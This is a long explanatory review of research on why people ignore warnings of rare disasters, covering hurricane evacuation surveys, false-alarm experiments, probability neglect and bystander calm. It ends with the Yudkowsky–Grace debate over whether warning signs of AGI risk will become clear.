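# Why people fail to act on warnings of rare catastrophic risks

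## What has to happen between a warning and an action

People who receive a warning of a catastrophe often do little or nothing about it. Since at least the early 1960s, social scientists have tried to explain why, mostly by studying hurricanes, floods, earthquakes and industrial accidents. The same question now arises about warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. These researchers study protective action, which is anything people do to reduce the harm from a threat they have been warned about, such as leaving town, buying insurance or pressing for a law. Most explanations of inaction are either that people did not believe the warning or that they believed it but could not act on it, because they lacked a car, money or somewhere to go, for example.

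Americans argued over these two explanations after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on August 29, 2005. According to *Being Black*, Zamore's student paper on the evacuation, between 100,000 and 150,000 of the city's roughly 460,000 residents did not or could not leave before the storm, despite a mandatory evacuation order. Michael Brown, who ran the Federal Emergency Management Agency, attributed much of the death toll to people who "chose not to leave". Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, also described staying as a choice and called it a mistake.

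*Why Did They "Choose" to Stay?*, by Stephens, Hamedani and colleagues, draws on interviews with 79 survivors of Hurricane Katrina, held three months after the storm. All 38 people who had left owned a vehicle, but only 54% of the 41 who had stayed did, which suggests that many of the stayers had no easy way out. The interviews also contain evidence that people stayed because they underestimated the hurricane, since 88% of the stayers talked about having done so, compared with 58% of the leavers.

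### The chain from warning to action

For a warning to lead to protective action, a person has to receive it, understand it, believe it, think it applies to them, think that some action would help, be able to take that action, and take it in time. The process can fail at any of these steps, and the failures look alike from outside. In a flood, for example, each one leaves the household still at home when the water arrives.

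The standard version of this chain is the Protective Action Decision Model, a flow chart that two American disaster researchers built from several decades of findings. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes a process that starts with a warning, a cue in the surroundings (a funnel cloud, the sea drawing back before a tsunami) or the sight of neighbours packing their cars. The person must then be exposed to the information, pay attention to it and understand it. These steps mostly happen without conscious thought, but any of them can fail. Tornado warnings on an English-language radio station did not reach the people of Saragosa, Texas, who listened to Spanish-language stations, and many people who hear a word like "millirem" do not know what it means.

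Information that reaches this stage shapes three sets of perceptions. The first concerns the threat, especially its possible effects on the person, such as death, injury, a wrecked house or lost work. The second concerns the available actions, including how well they protect and how much money, time, skill and cooperation from others they require. The third concerns the authorities, scientists, news media and employers, whom Lindell and Perry call stakeholders. People judge these stakeholders' expertise and honesty, and may hold them responsible for providing protection. People then ask in turn whether the threat is real, whether they themselves need protection, what could be done, which option is best, and whether it has to be done now.

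People who cannot answer one of these questions tend to look for more information. Disaster researchers call this milling, and the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reports that it happens whatever the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that carries it. Milling is sensible, since people who confirm a warning are more likely to comply with it, but it takes time, as do waiting for relatives to come home and packing the car. Lindell and Perry note that an ambiguous message can keep people looking for information until it is too late to leave. Delay is a worse problem when the danger has no predicted date. A forecast might give a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years, but that gives people no reason to bolt down the house this week rather than next.

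The model's flow chart ends with situational impediments, the conditions that stop people from doing what they have already decided to do. People may have no safe destination or route, no car (or only one, which a spouse has taken to work), a physical disability, or family members scattered across town. Those who reach this point and cannot reduce the danger may also try to manage their fear, which psychologists call emotion-focused coping.

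The model is more useful for describing the stages between a warning and an action than for explaining how one leads to the next. Few people go through every stage in order, and a sufficiently trusted or powerful source can get immediate compliance without any explanation. Lindell and Perry acknowledge that most studies have fitted a single equation to predict who acted, which cannot show whether one stage leads to another. The few studies that did test the links found only part of the pattern that the model predicts. Still, a later study, *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014), supports the model's broad outline. It found that the decision to leave depended most directly on the harm that households expected from the wind and the obstacles that they expected to meet in evacuating. Expected harm is a matter of belief and obstacles are a matter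 of means, although the obstacles were also the households' own forecasts rather than a measure of their actual difficulties.

### Disbelief, lack of means and the cases between

Disbelief here means judging that a threat is unreal, unlikely or mild, or that it will not affect oneself. This includes someone who accepts that a hurricane is coming but expects it to flood another neighbourhood. People lack means when they cannot act because they do not have the necessary money, transport, health, information, time, authority or cooperation from others. For example, a junior official may see a danger clearly but lack the authority to order anyone to move.

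Some common situations don't fit neatly under either definition, and missing information is the hardest to classify. Someone who never heard the evacuation order has not disbelieved it. In Zamore's reanalysis of the Katrina shelter survey, 17% of Black New Orleanians who had not heard the order left before the storm, compared with 54% of those who had heard it and found it clear. Information about what to do, such as where the buses stop, is a means, but information about the danger shapes belief. Zamore also points out that the warnings described a hurricane and did not mention that the levees might break. A resident who thought the house could withstand the wind and rain would look like a disbeliever in a survey, though that judgment may have been reasonable given what the warning said.

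Caring for others can lead people to leave or to stay. *Pet Ownership and Evacuation Prior to Hurricane Irene* summarises a study of a flood in Yuba County, California, which found that households with children were twice as likely to comply with evacuation orders as households without, while those with more dogs or cats were more likely to stay. Children can also delay a departure, because families seldom set off until everyone is together. A daughter who will not leave her bedridden mother could drive away alone, but if she would have left had there been an ambulance for her mother, she lacked the means to evacuate them both.

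The same test helps less with attachment to home, which neither a better forecast nor a free bus ride removes. The importance of this attachment is also easy to overrate. In the interviews by Stephens and colleagues, 26% of leavers and 17% of stayers mentioned it, a difference too small to mean anything in a sample of that size. Other people stay after weighing their options. *Choosing to Stay*, a historical article on Katrina narratives, describes many accounts in which people said they consciously decided to ride out the storm based on their own knowledge of the place. A household may understand the warning, accept that there is some chance of a flood, and be able to leave, but decide that the risk doesn't justify losing several days' pay and paying for a motel. Hilary Bergsieker, a co-author of the Stephens study, told NBC that asking why people did not leave presumes that leaving was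 best for everyone.

A person can also believe in the danger and have a full tank of petrol, but doubt that going anywhere would make them safer. Psychologists use the term response efficacy for how much a person thinks an action would reduce the harm. Researchers have measured it as a predictor of action in its own right. It needs to be considered separately because neither a more frightening warning nor a gift of money convinces people that acting would help.

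### Why a list of reasons does not give the remedy

Disbelief and lack of means need different remedies. People who doubt a warning need clearer forecasts, messengers they trust and a plain account of what the hazard would do to their street. Those who believe it but can't act on it need buses, cash, shelters that take pets, and time off work. An authority that confuses the two problems may send buses to people who see no reason to board them, or frighten people who have no way to leave.

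Many households, however, both disbelieve the warning and lack the means to leave. In an invented example, 100 households receive a warning and 60 stay. Of these, 20 disbelieve the warning but could leave, 15 believe it but lack the means, and 25 neither believe it nor have the means. If persuasion always convinces and money always supplies the missing means, persuasion alone would get 20 households to leave and money alone would get 15 to leave, while the remaining 25 would need both.

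| Households that stay | Number | Leave after persuasion alone | Leave after money alone | Leave after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Lack of means only | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Both barriers | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 15 | 60 |

Persuasion alone gets 20 households to leave, and money alone gets 15. Together they get all 60 to leave, because the other 25 need both.

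Asking each household for its main reason for staying does not measure what a remedy would achieve. Suppose 20 of the 25 households with both barriers mention disbelief and 5 mention money. The published table will show 40 households that did not believe the warning and 20 that could not afford to go. A reader would conclude that persuasion could solve two-thirds of the problem, when by itself it would solve one-third. If 5 of the 25 had mentioned disbelief and 20 had mentioned money, the table would show 25 and 35, and the reader would want to spend the budget on transport, even though the households and the remedies were the same.

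It is better to ask about each barrier separately. In the example, 45 households would report disbelief and 40 a lack of means. Those figures add up to 85, but there are only 60 households, so at least 25 must have both. The same arithmetic applies to the New Orleans interviews. If 88% of stayers underestimated the storm and 46% had no vehicle, then both were true of at least 34%, or about 14 of the 41. These are rough measures of disbelief and lack of means, and the sample was small and not random. But the overlap fits what Eisenman, Cordasco and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Disaster Planning and Risk Communication with Vulnerable Communities* after interviews with 58 evacuees in Houston's shelters, which was that removing the obstacles of transport and shelter would probably not be enough.

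*Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* (Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues, 1998) describes a randomised experiment that closely resembles the example. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil and causes lung cancer, and a cheap kit can detect it. The researchers recruited 1,897 people in and around Columbus, Ohio, where most homes had high levels. Everyone watched a short introductory video. Some people then received nothing more, while others received a video about the high local risk, a video on how to test together with an order form for kits starting at $7, or both. Nine or ten weeks later, the researchers asked who had ordered a test.

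| Ordered a radon test | Nothing further | Risk message | Easy ordering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided at the start | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Had already decided to test | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

Among people who had already decided to test, the risk message had almost no effect, while easier ordering quadrupled orders. Among the undecided, 42% of those who saw only the risk message went on at least to decide in favour of testing, against 19% of those who received nothing further, but they ordered no more tests than that second group. Orders from the undecided rose most when they received both the risk message and easier ordering. The evidence is weaker than the raw percentages suggest, because a statistical test found no significant extra effect from combining the two. Ordering a test also takes far less effort than fleeing a city, and the study left out everyone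 who had decided against testing.

The experiment also shows that the household example oversimplifies by treating the two barriers as independent. Among undecided people who saw only the how-to-test video, 36% at least decided to test, roughly double the figure for those who saw nothing further. The video did not discuss how common or serious high radon levels were, and viewers' estimates of the risk fell slightly. Making the action easy seems to have reduced how worried people needed to be before they would act. If evacuation works the same way, money alone would get more than 15 of the 60 households to leave, because some of the half-convinced would go once it cost them little.

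A lack of means can also affect what people believe. People who cannot leave may talk themselves out of fear, because it is hard to live with a danger they believe in and cannot escape. In interviews by Stephens and colleagues, people who had stayed spoke of faith and staying strong more often than those who had left, which the researchers interpreted as a way of adjusting to limited options. This evidence is suggestive at most, because people describing a storm three months later cannot reliably separate what they feared beforehand from what they told themselves once they were stuck. Disbelief can also leave people without the means to escape. A family that doubts the forecast on Friday and accepts it on Sunday may find the roads jammed, and will then truthfully report that it had no way out.

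No single kind of evidence separates the barriers completely. Surveys of people who stayed record the reasons they give, usually after the event. Comparisons of people who left with people who stayed show which beliefs and resources are associated with leaving, but not which of them caused it. Laboratory tests can isolate a cause, but the stakes are small and participants face no real danger. Field trials measure how a particular remedy affects the people who receive it, which is the evidence needed in the household example, but such trials are rare. Official inquiries reconstruct what people in authority knew and when, in cases chosen for investigation because they ended badly.

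## Why people discount warnings of rare events: theories and laboratory tests

People may ignore a warning of a rare disaster because acting costs too much, no disaster followed earlier warnings, the probability seems too small to matter, or nobody around them looks worried. Researchers have tested all four explanations in the laboratory, often by giving participants exact probabilities that a real household wouldn't know.

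### Cost against expected harm

On average, protective action pays when the harm it prevents is greater than its cost. If p is the probability of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss that the action would prevent and C the cost of acting, the rule is to act when

p × L × e > C, which is the same as p > C / (L × e).

Suppose a flood would cost a household $100,000, and $3,000 would buy complete protection. The threshold is then 3,000 / 100,000, or 3%, so a household that does nothing about a 2% chance of flooding may still fully believe the forecast. If the same $3,000 would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 6%. This is why people who accept that the danger is real may still not act if they doubt response efficacy. Counting lives as well as property lowers the threshold. If the flood would also bring a 1% chance of a death in the household, and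 the household values a life at $10 million, the expected loss from a flood rises by another $100,000 and the threshold for complete protection falls to 1.5%.

Poverty raises the threshold mainly because poor households often pay more to take the same action. A family with savings spends $3,000 to leave. A family without savings might borrow the $3,000, repay $6,000, and lose another $6,000 in wages when an employer dismisses someone for missing shifts, which brings its cost to $12,000 and its threshold to 12%. A forecast of 5% therefore justifies leaving only for the family with savings. A dollar also matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, but that applies to flood damage as well as to a motel bill, so it does not by itself make staying more sensible.

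Those figures are invented, but evacuating does have drawbacks. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) lists travel expenses, dangers on the highway, inconvenience and looting among residents' concerns about evacuating. A reader who commented on Outside the Beltway's *Why Don’t People Listen To Evacuation Warnings?*, a 2018 blog post about Hurricane Florence, had stayed put during an earlier hurricane. The reader had no savings, no family within 1,000 miles and employers who might have fired anyone who missed work, and described the choice as one between financial ruin and what seemed a low chance of injury.

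Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, tested how closely people follow the cost rule when they know all the numbers. They gave 207 people at the University of Arkansas $25 each. Drawing a black ball would cost them $20 unless they had paid $5 beforehand for protection. Someone who cares only about average winnings should start paying when the probability of a black ball passes 5/20, or 25%. The researchers raised that probability from 5% to 30% in steps of five points. Only 13% of participants paid for protection when the probability was 10%, and 70% paid when it was 30%. Twenty-nine percent started paying at 15% or below, which is more cautious than the rule requires. About 30% switched back and forth between paying and not paying as the probability rose, which no fixed attitude to risk can explain, though most of them did so at only one step.

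People respond sensibly to probability and cost when they are told both. But a household in a hurricane's path has to guess how likely the water is to reach its street, how much damage it would do and how much leaving would help. Researchers who later try to explain the household's choice also have to guess, which is the main objection to the cost explanation. Some combination of costs and probabilities makes staying look reasonable for almost anyone who stayed. The explanation is therefore testable, and useful, only if researchers measure the costs separately, for example by asking about savings and job security, or by paying the costs and seeing who then leaves.

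### False alarms

Some distrust of warnings is justified, because even good forecasters issue mostly false alarms when disasters are rare. Suppose disaster strikes on 1% of occasions, and forecasters warn before every disaster but also on 20% of safe occasions. In 1,000 occasions there will be 10 disasters and 198 false alarms, so the chance that disaster follows a warning is 10 in 208, or about 4.8%. If forecasters warn on 50% of safe occasions, there will be 495 false alarms, and the chance falls to 10 in 505, or about 2%.

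| In 1,000 occasions | Warnings on 20% of safe occasions | Warnings on 50% of safe occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters, all with a warning | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 198 | 495 |
| Chance of disaster after a warning | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Cost of acting on every warning, at $3,000 each | $624,000 | $1,515,000 |
| Cost of ignoring every warning, at $100,000 per disaster | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A household with a 3% threshold should act on a warning that implies a 4.8% chance of a flood and ignore one that implies a 2% chance. The poorer household, with a 12% threshold, should ignore both warnings, although it would lose just as much in a flood.

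Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same reasoning to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who spend an hour running up the hill lose about $60 of work, and a wolf would take about $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his warnings could then be false, even if he judges the odds perfectly. By this standard, the villagers gave up too soon when they stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

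Experience is also a poor guide to whether a forecaster is worth heeding. In the example above, someone who has lived through nine warnings has a 64% chance of having seen only false alarms if the warnings came from the more careful forecasters, and an 84% chance if they came from the less careful ones. Nine false alarms in a row are therefore only weak evidence that one can ignore the tenth warning.

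If false alarms make people stop listening, forecasters may do better by warning less often. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share of people who comply equals w, the probability at which forecasters start to warn. If they warn at 30%, for example, 30% of people comply. When protection costs almost nothing, forecasters following the ordinary cost rule would warn at the slightest chance of danger, but then nobody would respond. At that cost, the benefit of the warnings is proportional to w × (1 − w²), which is greatest when w is 1/√3, or about 58%. Britain's Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. For rare events and users who are very intolerant of false alarms, though, choosing the best threshold reduces costs by less than 5%, because forecasters hardly ever give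 a rare event such a high probability. Roulston and Smith assumed the link between false alarms and compliance, and they acknowledge that researchers understand it poorly.

Experiments on false alarms go back at least to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who threatened participants with painful electric shocks and then cancelled them. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Recent work has measured how much this "cry wolf" effect changes what people do.

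Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 British adults for an online game of ten seasons. Participants started each season with 500 points, worth £5, which they would lose if extreme weather struck. They saw a forecast of the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and stated the most they would pay for full protection. One group saw accurate forecasts. Another saw forecasts that produced false alarms in about half of the first nine seasons, and a third saw forecasts that failed to warn of extreme weather about as often. All three groups saw accurate forecasts in the tenth season, so any difference between them came from their earlier experience.

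| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Prone to missing extreme weather | 349 points | 202 points |

A history of false alarms had a small effect, reducing the average offer after a warning by 25 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. People with that history still offered 135 points more with a warning than without one. Missed events made people more willing to pay whether or not there was a warning. Extreme weather struck in about half of all seasons, so participants were learning about a common danger from plenty of feedback, which is the study's main weakness as evidence about rare events.

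The wording of a warning affects how much damage a false alarm does. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could either pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Depending on the group, students saw the probability of a loss in each round, a recommendation to pay or take the risk, both, or neither. Probabilities were better than recommendations at getting students to abandon their usual choice in rounds where it was wrong, and the cry-wolf effect was stronger for recommendations. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the false certainty of recommendations. A student told to pay may feel misled when no loss occurs, whereas a forecast of 80% allows for that outcome. Giving students both the probability and the recommendation captured most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up, explaining how the recommendations worked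 was a poor substitute for giving probabilities.

People can be too tolerant of false alarms when they read about a warning system's error rates instead of experiencing them. Ugarov and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay for signals with stated error rates. When the probability of a black ball was only 10% or 20%, participants offered about 61 cents too much for signals that gave false alarms but never missed a black ball. The researchers think people did not distinguish between false alarms and misses. A given false-alarm rate leads to more wasted payments when danger is rare, because there are more safe occasions on which a false alarm can occur. False alarms also made people distrust all-clears. When an all-clear guaranteed safety, 28% still paid for protection if the signal sometimes gave false alarms, compared with 5% if it never made mistakes. The British experiment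 found no such effect.

It is harder to tell whether false alarms matter in real disasters. Reviewers disagree even about how to count a well-known laboratory study of weather warnings, which Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite it as evidence for a cry-wolf effect, but Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, cite it as evidence against one because lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly change how many people complied.

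Tornadoes provide much of the field evidence, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from the economists Simmons and Sutter, who found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a higher share of recent warnings had been false. They controlled for the frequency and strength of tornadoes and how much notice people had. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons uses the finding to argue that cutting false alarms has merit, even though it means missing some storms. Deaths are a better measure than people's memories of how they responded. But as Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out, forecast accuracy probably varies with where people live, and so do income and other things that affect how people respond.

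In surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states, Lim and colleagues found that the actual rate of false tornado warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they reported taking protective action. On average, about 87% of the warnings in a participant's county over the previous five years had been false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where all of them had been. The actual rate also did not correlate with how common people thought false alarms were. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to report acting, perhaps because those who pay close attention to warnings both shelter more and notice more false alarms. The study relied on people's own reports, and false-alarm rates were so high in most counties that they varied little, which made any effect hard to detect.

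Other surveys found different results. *Cry Wolf Effect?* describes an earlier survey of 804 Americans in which a county's actual record of false alarms predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a study of 997 residents of the Kyushu region of Japan, also found no significant link between the actual and perceived share of false alarms, but people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. In all three surveys, people's impressions had little relation to the actual record, so reducing false alarms may not do much for trust unless people notice the improvement.

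Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how often false alarms occur and whether people understand why. According to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a single false alarm does not usually reduce people's response to the next warning if they understand why it happened, but repeated false alarms can reduce it. In July 2020, a siren in Carnation, Washington, mistakenly warned that the dam upstream had failed. Residents, who would have had an hour at most to get out, filled the roads. Nautilus reports seven more false alarms over the next four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming. One resident who had feared for her life in 2020 said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. Yet the director of the local senior centre thought the experience had left her organisation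 better prepared.

People who control an alarm may switch it off to avoid false alarms. Ugarov and colleagues recount that the general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig was off because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. A blowout on the rig killed 11 workers in 2010, and having the alarm off may have increased the number of deaths.

Peter McCluskey, an investor, defends a broad version of this scepticism in Bayesian Investor's *If Anyone Builds It* (2025), his review of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He recommends starting from the assumption that "nothing ever happens", meaning that the future will mostly resemble the past and most alarming news won't matter. This assumption has helped him make money in the stock market, but he describes its exceptions as painful. His main example is COVID-19, which found him complacent because pandemics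 over the previous century had harmed the United States less than alarmists predicted.

McCluskey's other example is hurricanes. In a 2005 post on Bayesian Investor, he recalled being on an island off Rhode Island in 1985 as Hurricane Gloria approached. The television forecast was for winds that might reach 135 to 175 miles per hour, while the marine radio forecast was for gusts of less than 105, which proved about right. Viewers who learn to discount exaggerated forecasts may also discount an accurate one. McCluskey suspects this happened before Katrina, when broadcasters also softened an official bulletin they found hard to believe.

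The table of false alarms shows that the rule can be usually right but still expensive. With the more careful forecasters, someone who ignores every warning is right 95% of the time, but loses $376,000 more over 1,000 occasions than someone who acts on every warning. The rule suits someone who wants to make correct predictions, or an investor who can limit the size of each bet. It suits a household much less well, and it is worst for a disaster that nobody would survive, because nobody would be left to learn that the rule had failed. McCluskey thinks people should presume that apocalyptic warnings are hype but be ready to change their minds, and that they should change their minds about AI.

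### Neglect of small probabilities

People might also ignore a rare danger because they treat a small probability as if it were zero. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 50% chance of losing $2,000 both carry an expected loss of $1,000, so each justifies spending up to that much on protection. A cautious person should be keener to insure against the rare loss, because losing $100,000 could be ruinous. Yet in the 1970s, the economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that many American homeowners in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, even though the federal government subsidised it.

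In laboratory experiments published in 1977, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues offered people insurance against drawing a losing ball from an urn, at a price equal to the average loss. They then made the losing ball rarer and the loss larger, keeping the average loss the same. Fewer people bought insurance as the loss became rarer, although a cautious person would have had more reason to buy it. One interpretation is that people do not worry about a danger until its probability passes some minimum level.

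Unlike this minimum, the threshold in the cost rule falls as the possible loss grows. Someone who ignores any chance below one in a hundred will not pay to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a terrible event, even when the loss would be large enough for the cost rule to justify paying. Roulston and Smith mention the 1977 experiments when discussing a similar feature of their model, in which people who are intolerant of false alarms ignore warnings of very unlikely events even if acting costs nothing.

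Later experiments have not consistently found this neglect. Ugarov and colleagues note that Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) found no under-insurance against unlikely losses in the laboratory. Ugarov and colleagues' own participants did not under-insure on average after receiving a signal either. But the lowest probability in that protection task was 5%, well above the yearly chance of a flood in many flood-prone places. Laboratory participants also have little else to think about when an experimenter tells them the odds and asks for a decision, whereas a homeowner may go years without anyone raising the subject.

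People seem to under-insure against rare natural disasters in ordinary life, and Ugarov and colleagues report that demand for insurance rises immediately after a disaster. Difficulty with small probabilities should not by itself cause this rise, since a recent flood does not usually make the next one much more likely. One proposed explanation is that people give too much weight to recent events, so they buy too little insurance after quiet years and too much after a bad one.

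The period over which people consider a risk also matters. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). A person who decides each year that 1% is too small to bother with can therefore remain unprotected against that 26% risk over a 30-year mortgage.

In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther list six biases that keep people from preparing for disasters. Myopia leads people to focus on the immediate cost of protection and neglect the later benefit. Amnesia is forgetting how bad the last disaster felt, and optimism is expecting the next one to happen to somebody else. Inertia is the tendency to do nothing when unsure what to do. Because of simplification, people who face a long list of tasks may do one or two and feel prepared. Herding is copying what other people do.

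Outside the Beltway quotes an op-ed that applies these biases to Hurricane Sandy, which struck the northeastern United States in 2012. The day before the storm arrived, New Jersey residents thought there was an 80% chance of hurricane-force winds, far above the official estimates. Yet only 20% of the residents surveyed had a preparedness plan, and 40 people drowned after failing to heed warnings to leave flood-prone coastal areas. Because residents overestimated the danger to the region, neglect of a small probability does not explain their inaction. The op-ed attributes it to herding, since few of their neighbours were preparing, and to optimism, a form of disbelief in which residents thought the storm would affect others but not them.

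The op-ed does not say how many of the unprepared residents lacked savings, a car or somewhere to go, so the survey cannot show how much of the inaction was due to optimism. Like the cost explanation, the list of six biases is hard to test, because one of them will fit almost any case in which people did nothing. The ideas are easier to test as advice. The op-ed recommends replacing long checklists with short ones that rank steps by importance, starting with the one to take if a household will take only one. An experiment could compare how many households prepare after receiving each kind of checklist.

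### Other people's calm

In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley tested the effect of other people's calm by piping white smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Grace (2021), an essay by the researcher Katja Grace about warnings of AI risk, quotes a summary of the results. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke. When students sat in groups of three, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If each group member had decided independently and been as likely to respond as a student alone, someone would have responded in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Only 10% of students responded when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

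The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person is privately worried but takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Grace distinguishes two ways this can happen. People may conclude from the others' calm that the smoke is harmless, which is the explanation Latané and Darley favoured, or they may still suspect a fire but stay seated because they do not want to look frightened. Better evidence might move people who think the smoke is harmless, but those who fear embarrassment already believe there is a danger and need somebody else to stand up first.

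Eight groups of students is a small sample, though the gap between 38% and 98% is very unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger problem is that the smoke was ambiguous and the students had little evidence except one another's reactions. Looking to others is a form of milling, and it is often sensible. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming ballistic missile and did not correct it for 38 minutes. Nautilus describes how people conferred with neighbours in driveways and noticed that no air-raid sirens were sounding. The lack of sirens correctly suggested that there was no attack. Other people's calm is misleading mainly when everyone is copying everyone else and nobody has independent evidence.

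Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, used the smoke experiment in an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm that turned out to be a real fire. People leave anyway because the alarm makes leaving socially acceptable. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky claimed that there will be no such alarm for AGI. As Grace understands him, no development will make the danger so plain that people can worry about it together without embarrassment, and things will look much the same until AGI arrives. On this reading, people who are waiting for an alarm will wait until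 it is too late, and should act on the evidence they already have.

Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment probably makes people less cautious, but thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about how they overcome it. Her first objection is that real fire alarms often don't get people to leave. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rang while the smoke came in, and participants surrounded by actors stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some customers there were reportedly reluctant to leave before finishing their meals or paying, though she is not sure how well supported this explanation for the deaths is.

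She also doubts that alarms create the shared understanding that Yudkowsky describes. Most alarms go off when there is no fire, so people who hear one together still don't know whether there is a fire. People also sometimes ignore alarms, so nobody can be certain that the others will think leaving is reasonable. Grace suggests that an alarm may instead help by giving a nervous person an objective reason to point to. Someone who gets up to look for a fire because of a smell may seem foolish, but an alarm would give them an excuse. Other evidence can provide a partial excuse, so concern can grow without any single decisive event.

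Grace argues that being watched slows people's response to a danger but does not stop it. Evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. She compares this to a society that believes the world is flat, where evidence and argument could change people's minds gradually without one undeniable event. She advises people to correct their own judgment for the general bias towards looking unconcerned, and to find ways of reducing that bias in public discussion.

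The filmed alarm is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it first appears, because the actors had agreed to sit still, whereas three worried strangers might each welcome an alarm as an excuse to leave. Grace's broader point does not depend on the film, however. In the original experiment, three of the eight groups responded without an alarm, so the others' calm did not stop everyone from acting.

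Yudkowsky and Grace disagree most about whether the evidence will become clearer before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky expects the signs of danger to stay ambiguous, which would leave gradual discussion with little evidence to draw on. Grace thinks they may become clearer, but people would then have to respond fast enough, and she admits that the usual process does not look obviously up to the challenge. McCluskey's 2025 review contains a small piece of evidence for her account. He notes that national security professionals who had previously said little about the subject endorsed the book under review, and he thinks the book may be most useful in showing people that they can express worries they already have without seeming weird. That would remove some of the embarrassment without an alarm, but it would not solve the coordination problem facing AI companies, whose leaders can admit the danger openly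 and still expect to lose by slowing down alone.

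## What people who stayed say about why they stayed

Researchers usually study why people stay in the path of a hurricane by asking them, most often after the storm. The answers are hard to interpret because the same replies can support the view that people were unable to leave or the view that they misjudged the danger.

### The survey in Houston's shelters

The best-known survey of this kind took place in Houston from September 10 to 12, 2005, less than two weeks after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans. Interviewers working for the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University questioned 680 evacuees. According to Zamore, they visited the Astrodome, two exhibition and convention centres and five Red Cross shelters, and picked people at random by counting beds or people passing a doorway. Nine in ten of those they approached agreed to take part.

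In a 2006 paper in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Brodie and colleagues reported people's main reasons for staying. Thirty-four percent said they had no car or other way to leave, 28% said they had thought the storm would be less bad than it was, and 12% said they were physically unable to leave or were caring for someone who was. The other 26% gave a different reason or none. Whether disbelief or lack of means was more common depends on how one groups these answers.

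| How the main reasons are sorted | Disbelief | Lack of means | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only having no car or other way out counts as lack of means | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Being unable to leave, or caring for someone who was, also counts | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| As above, with all the remaining answers counted as disbelief | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| As above, with all the remaining answers counted as lack of means | 28% | 72% | 0% |

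Because poor health counts as a lack of means, 46% is a better estimate than 34%. About a quarter of the stayers are still unclassified, and if nearly all of them doubted the danger, doubt would be a more common reason than lack of means. Even their exact words might not show which reason applied. Someone who waited too long may have doubted the forecast until Sunday, or may have spent Saturday looking for a lift. Someone who stayed to guard the house may have expected burglars but no flood, or may have known that they could never afford to replace stolen belongings.

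The gap between 34% and 28% is also too small to rely on. About 37% of Zamore's respondents, all of them Black, had left before the storm. If the same share of the whole sample had left, roughly 430 people answered the question about staying, and a six-point difference is within sampling error.

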